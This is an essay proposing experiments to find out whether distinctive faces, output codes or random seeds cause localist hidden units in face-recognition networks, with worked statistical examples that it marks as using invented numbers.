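Distinctive looks, output codes and chance can each cause a network to form localist units for some people and not others, so a single trained network is not enough to tell which is responsible. An experiment can separate these explanations by varying the faces, codes and random seeds independently. A brief search found no study that has done this. The closest is work by Gale and colleagues on artificial classes, which varied the shared feature and the output code in separate experiments but did not test combinations of the two.

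The design below uses the 40-person task of Vankov and Bowers, with ten photographs of each person and a network of 500 hidden units. The same steps apply to a larger face-recognition network trained from scratch. Averaging over all 40 people shows whether a condition produces selective units, and comparing people shows which of them the units are selective for.

At this scale, the experiment takes little compute. For *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 60 convolutional networks, each on up to 50,000 small images, in about four hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, the 200 networks in the main experiment would take about 13 hours.

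### Scoring the faces before training

Score everyone for distinctiveness before training any network, so that the hidden units cannot influence the scores. Four scores cover different versions of the explanation:

- Pixel distance: align the photographs by the eyes, average each person's ten, and measure the distance from this average to the nearest other person's average.
- Embedding distance: do the same with embeddings from a recognition network that was trained separately on other people.
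- Best attribute: for each attribute, take the share of the person's photographs that show it and subtract the share of everyone else's that do. Keep the highest result.
- Consistency: use the entropy H from Leroy and colleagues, but average it over attributes for each person, not over people for each attribute. A low value means that the person looks much the same each time.

If Anna wears glasses in all ten of her photographs, and 12 of the other 390 also show glasses, her best-attribute score is 1.00 − 0.03 = 0.97. If Ben has a beard in eight of his ten photographs, and 39 of the other 390 also show beards, his score is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. This score is the informedness of the attribute, so a hidden unit could match it by detecting only that attribute.

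Pixel distance can be high for a face that isn't distinctive, because a turned head or a bright lamp changes many pixels. Embedding distance is less sensitive to lighting, but the embedding may be most sensitive to the same attributes as the network under study. Leroy and colleagues found that largely the same attributes had the most influence on the embeddings of two recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace.

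It would be better to choose one of the scores as the main test in advance. With 40 people, a correlation between a score and the results has to exceed about 0.31 to be significant at the 5% level. Testing all four scores, and dividing the significance level by four to allow for this, raises that threshold to about 0.39.

Everyone should also have the same number of photographs, taken on the same number of occasions. Ten photographs from one afternoon look more alike than ten from different years, which could inflate the localist gap.

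### Crossing faces, codes and seeds

The main experiment compares one-hot codes with random distributed codes. Both should use 40 output units, with 20 of them on in each distributed code. This removes the difference in output size that complicated Gale and colleagues' comparison.

Both conditions can also use the same loss, because the method in *Beyond One-hot Encoding* works for any set of codes, including one-hot codes. It measures the distance from the network's output to each class's code and converts the distances into probabilities. The study used it to retrain the top two layers of AlexNet on ImageNet and on a large collection of scenes, so random codes are practical for bigger networks too.

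The procedure for the distributed codes is:

1. Draw 40 random codes and keep them for the whole experiment.
2. Assign the codes to the 40 people at random. Do this ten times, making sure that nobody gets the same code twice.
3. For each assignment, train ten networks with different seeds until they reach the same training loss.
4. For each person in each network, record the largest localist gap of any hidden unit.

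This produces 100 networks and 4,000 gaps. Repeating it with one-hot codes brings the total to 200 networks.

The assignments need to mix people and codes thoroughly. Moving every code along by four people each time would give ten different assignments, but the first person would share codes only with the fifth, the ninth and so on. The 40 people would fall into four groups with no codes in common, so a difference between the groups could come from either the faces or the codes. Random assignments almost never have this problem.

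| Change | Distinctive looks | Output codes | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seed, same codes | The same people are favoured | The same people are favoured | Different people are favoured |
| Distributed codes reassigned | The same people are favoured | Whoever now has the favoured codes | No pattern |
| One-hot codes reassigned | The same people are favoured | No consistent favourites | No pattern |
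| Rare attribute added to an ordinary person | That person's gap grows | No change | No change on average |
| Photographs assigned to classes at random | No consistent favourites | Classes with the favoured codes | No pattern |

For example, suppose the network develops a localist unit for Anna with nine of ten seeds, but for Ben with only one. If they swap distributed codes and Anna still gets a unit with about nine seeds, her advantage comes from her photographs. If the counts reverse, it comes from the code. A difference as large as nine to one would be very unlikely if chance alone determined who got a unit.

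The one-hot networks also provide a check on the procedure. One-hot codes are interchangeable, so reassigning them should make no difference on average. A clear difference would point to a bug or a mistake in the analysis.

The networks with distributed codes can also be used to test the interference argument, which predicts that a person's gap will be larger in the assignments where their code is further from their closest lookalike's.

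### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. The example uses the 4,000 gaps from the networks with distributed codes. Some training runs produce larger gaps for everyone, so the first step is to subtract each network's average gap from its individual gaps.

| Variance | Value | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Between seeds, for the same person and code | 0.0400 | Seed |
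| Between a person's ten code averages | 0.0140 | Code + seed/10 |
| Between the 40 people's overall averages | 0.0514 | Face + code/10 + seed/100 |

Averaging over ten seeds reduces the variance due to the seed to a tenth but does not remove it, so the remainder has to be subtracted:

seed = 0.0400

code = 0.0140 − 0.0400/10 = 0.0100

face = 0.0514 − 0.0140/10 = 0.0500

The total is 0.1000, of which the face accounts for 50%, the seed for 40% and the code for 10%. The code's share includes the effects of the code itself and of its pairing with a particular face. A regression with one term for each person and one for each code can separate these. For example, the codes themselves might account for 0.006 and the pairings for 0.004.

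Repeating the experiment with ten seeds but only one code assignment would have given a variance between people of about 0.060, after removing the effect of the seed. A researcher might have attributed all of this variance to the faces, although a sixth of it comes from the codes.

The face's share can include more than the effect of distinctiveness. If the distinctiveness score has a correlation of 0.6 with people's average gaps, it explains 36% of the variance between people, or about 0.019 of the total variance of 0.100. The rest of the face's share could come from consistent lighting, a shared background or features that the score misses.

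These estimates are also uncertain because there are only 40 people. If their averages are roughly normally distributed, the 95% interval for the face component runs from 0.033 to 0.083. More seeds would barely narrow it, but more people would.

The example so far concerns who gets selective units. Comparing the average gaps in the two code conditions, before subtracting anything, can show why these units arise at all. If the average is 0.30 with distributed codes and 0.05 with one-hot codes, the type of code strongly affects whether selective units form, even though the choice of code explains only 10% of the variation in who gets them.

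### Changing the photographs

If a person's advantage stays with the photographs, the next step is to find out which part of them is responsible.

An experimenter can test the effect of glasses by adding the same pair to all ten training photographs of a person with low distinctiveness scores. Nobody else in the training set should wear similar glasses, so each set can have only one edited person, and testing 20 people takes 20 sets. The experimenter then trains a classifier on each set, using the same codes and seeds as for the unedited set, and compares the person's gaps with and without the glasses.

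The next step is to add the same glasses to one, four and nine other people. The first person's photographs stay the same, but the glasses become less useful for identifying that person as more people wear them. If the unit formed because of a shortcut, the gain should shrink sharply as soon as someone else wears the glasses. If the gain remains, something else about the edited photographs may be responsible.

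The editing itself may leave a trace, such as blurred skin around the frames or a faint texture. If the trace appears in all ten photographs of one person, the classifier can use it as a shortcut too. Running everyone's photographs through the same editor prevents this. For people who should not have glasses, the editor can add them and then remove them again.

To test whether hair explains the advantage, it is better to crop every face to the same oval than to mask the hair, because a mask that follows the hair's outline hides its colour but leaves its shape visible. If the favoured person then loses the advantage, the cause was outside the oval, but it could be the ears or the background rather than the hair. Swapping hair between a favoured person and an ordinary one is a more specific test, because the advantage should move with the hair if hair was responsible.

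Skin tone is easiest to test with synthetic faces, because some face generators have separate settings for skin and shape. An experimenter can create a person with dark skin and place identical images of that person in two training sets, one where almost everyone else has light skin and one where dark skin is common. If the person's gap consistently differs between the two sets, the difference must come from the other people in them.

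Leroy and colleagues warn that editing one attribute of a face may change others, as when ageing a face also changes its hair colour. They also checked that their edited faces still counted as the same person. In one of their ArcFace models, the average distance was 0.29 between photographs of the same person and about 1.00 between different people, so an edit that moves a face by 0.9 has in effect turned it into a different person's.

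Once a network is trained, edited photographs can also show whether a unit responds to the person or to the attribute. Remove the glasses from the favoured person, add them to others, and record the unit's mean activation in each case. These values are again invented:

| | With glasses | Without glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Other people | 0.60 | 0.05 |

attribute effect = [(0.90 − 0.30) + (0.60 − 0.05)] / 2 = 0.575

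person effect = [(0.90 − 0.60) + (0.30 − 0.05)] / 2 = 0.275

This unit responds mainly to glasses, with a smaller response to Anna herself.

### Planting a cue

A coloured patch is simpler to test than glasses or hair, which vary in many ways that an experimenter cannot fully control. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs. During training, they added a red patch to cats and a blue patch to dogs with 90% probability. The network was 96.5% accurate on test images with the same patches, but only 54% accurate when the patch colours were random.

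When the training images were grouped by their activations in four layers, one common sequence of groups contained 4,578 images. Of these, 4,576 had a blue patch and 4,526 showed dogs, so at least 50 cats with blue patches were grouped with the dogs. The layers separated the images by patch colour more than by animal.

This is good evidence that a planted cue can dominate a network's representations, but it does not show whether single units detected the patch. The grouping used whole layers, so a distributed code could produce the same result. Because both classes had an equally reliable patch, the experiment also could not test whether a cue makes one class more likely than another to get a selective unit.

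An experimenter could adapt the method to faces by adding a patch to all ten photographs of one ordinary person out of 40, then repeating the experiment with the patch in only nine of them and in only five. A patch of five by five pixels would cover 1.5% of a 45 by 37 pixel image. A unit that detects only the patch is localist for the person when all ten photographs have it, but not when nine or five do, because the unit does not respond to the photographs without a patch. With nine patched photographs, its recall at perfect precision would still be 0.9.

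If the person's gap does not increase even when all ten photographs contain the patch, a reliable short-cut is not enough to produce a localist unit under these training conditions. This would be strong evidence against the short-cut version of the distinctiveness explanation.

### Assigning photographs to classes at random

Another test is to shuffle the 400 photographs into 40 classes of ten. The photographs, the arbitrary codes and the many-to-one task stay the same, but the members of a class no longer look alike. If localist units are as common as before, they do not require class members to look alike. If the units disappear, arbitrary codes and a many-to-one task are not enough to produce them, even with real photographs.

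Localist units would still be possible for every random class. There are only 400 photographs, each with 1,665 pixel values. Unless one photograph is an exact weighted combination of others, any ten photographs have a set of weights that gives a hidden unit a high sum for those ten and a low sum for the other 390. The test therefore measures whether training produces such units.

Networks can learn the task. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 random labels. A network with one hidden layer of 512 units, about the size of Vankov and Bowers's, learned 99.34% of the labels. Its accuracy on new images was 10.61%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, a much larger network learned 95.20% of over a million random labels.

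Weight decay and data augmentation, both common in training, would interfere with the comparison and should be off in every condition, including the one with real people. AlexNet failed to learn the random labels when Zhang and colleagues used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, also avoided data augmentation, which adds altered copies of each image, such as mirror images. The copies share a label, so the network learns to ignore the differences between them.

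The shuffle should be completely random, even though about ten of the 400 photographs will keep their original codes by chance. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) points out that preventing these matches leaves information in the labels. If no photograph of Anna can have her original code, any photograph with that code must be of someone else.

Selectivity has to be measured on the training photographs, because a new photograph does not belong to any random class. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) does this with a version of class-conditional mean selectivity. The networks trained on real people also have to be measured on their training photographs, since these may produce larger gaps than new ones.

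Earlier studies of random labels suggest what to expect, although they did not look for localist units. Maennel and colleagues proved for a simplified case that, even with random labels, the first-layer weights align on average with the main directions in which the images vary. They found the same tendency in networks trained on CIFAR-10. First-layer units might therefore respond to lighting or hair because these vary a lot between photographs, rather than because they help to identify anyone.

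Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained on random labels lost accuracy faster than others when units were removed. This suggests that memorising makes a network depend more on individual units, but a unit can be important without being selective for one class.

More recent work suggests that chance plays a larger part when labels are random. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks with different starting weights on the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they became more confident and disagreed more. Networks trained on the true labels largely agreed on both sets of images. Gu and Tresp (2019) had summarised a similar conclusion in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* as "One way to Learn and N ways to Memorize". Which random classes get selective units may therefore also vary more between seeds, but these comparisons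 do not establish that.

Random labels also take longer to learn. According to the curves Attri and Guth fitted, a network needs about 12 passes through 50,000 images to reach 95% training accuracy with true labels and about 36 with random ones. Because gaps grow with training, experimenters should compare the networks both at the same training loss and after the same number of passes.

A partial shuffle can help to show what a unit represents. An experimenter can swap the output codes of one photograph of Anna and one of Ben, then train the network until it gives both photographs their new codes. If Anna's unit responds to the photograph of Ben that now has her code, it follows the output code. If it responds to the photograph of Anna that now has Ben's code, it follows her appearance, and other units must correct the network's output for the swapped photographs.

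A related open question, raised by Gale and colleagues, is whether a network trained on two random mixtures of dog and cat pictures would still find features common to each mixture. They suggested that it might, especially in small classes, where accidental similarities are more likely. Classes of ten photographs are small enough for this to be a concern, so it is worth scoring the random classes for distinctiveness too.

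### What can go wrong

Attributes tend to occur together. Kroeger and Bindschaedler also trained a network to classify celebrities as bald or by hair colour. They found that one group of images classified as grey-haired consisted of men in formal suits, and concluded that clothing had probably influenced the network. In such a network, changing only the hair might not switch off a unit that seems to detect grey hair. Before editing, it is therefore useful to list which attributes occur together in the photographs and to test each one separately.

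Thresholds can hide or exaggerate differences. Suppose Anna's largest gap averages 0.55 over many seeds and Ben's averages 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for both. If the gaps are normally distributed, the shares of networks in which each has a localist unit are:

| Threshold | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 1% |

The difference between Anna and Ben is the same in each row, but it looks important only at a threshold of 0.5. The main analysis should therefore use the gaps themselves, with counts at several thresholds as a supplement.

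The training method can also change how selective all the units are. Morcos and colleagues found much lower class selectivity in networks that used batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations during training. An experiment should therefore use batch normalisation in every condition or in none.

Testing many units produces false positives. With 500 hidden units and 40 people, each network has 20,000 unit-person pairs, and if each were tested at P < 0.01, about 200 would pass by chance. Recording only the largest gap for each person avoids these separate tests, but the largest of 500 values can also be high by chance. Measuring the largest gap in untrained networks shows how large it tends to be before any learning.

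Using more networks does not increase the number of faces. The 4,000 gaps in the worked example come from only 40 people, each with one distinctiveness score. If an analysis treated the gaps as independent, a correlation of 0.03 between score and gap would appear significant, but a sample of 40 people requires 0.31.
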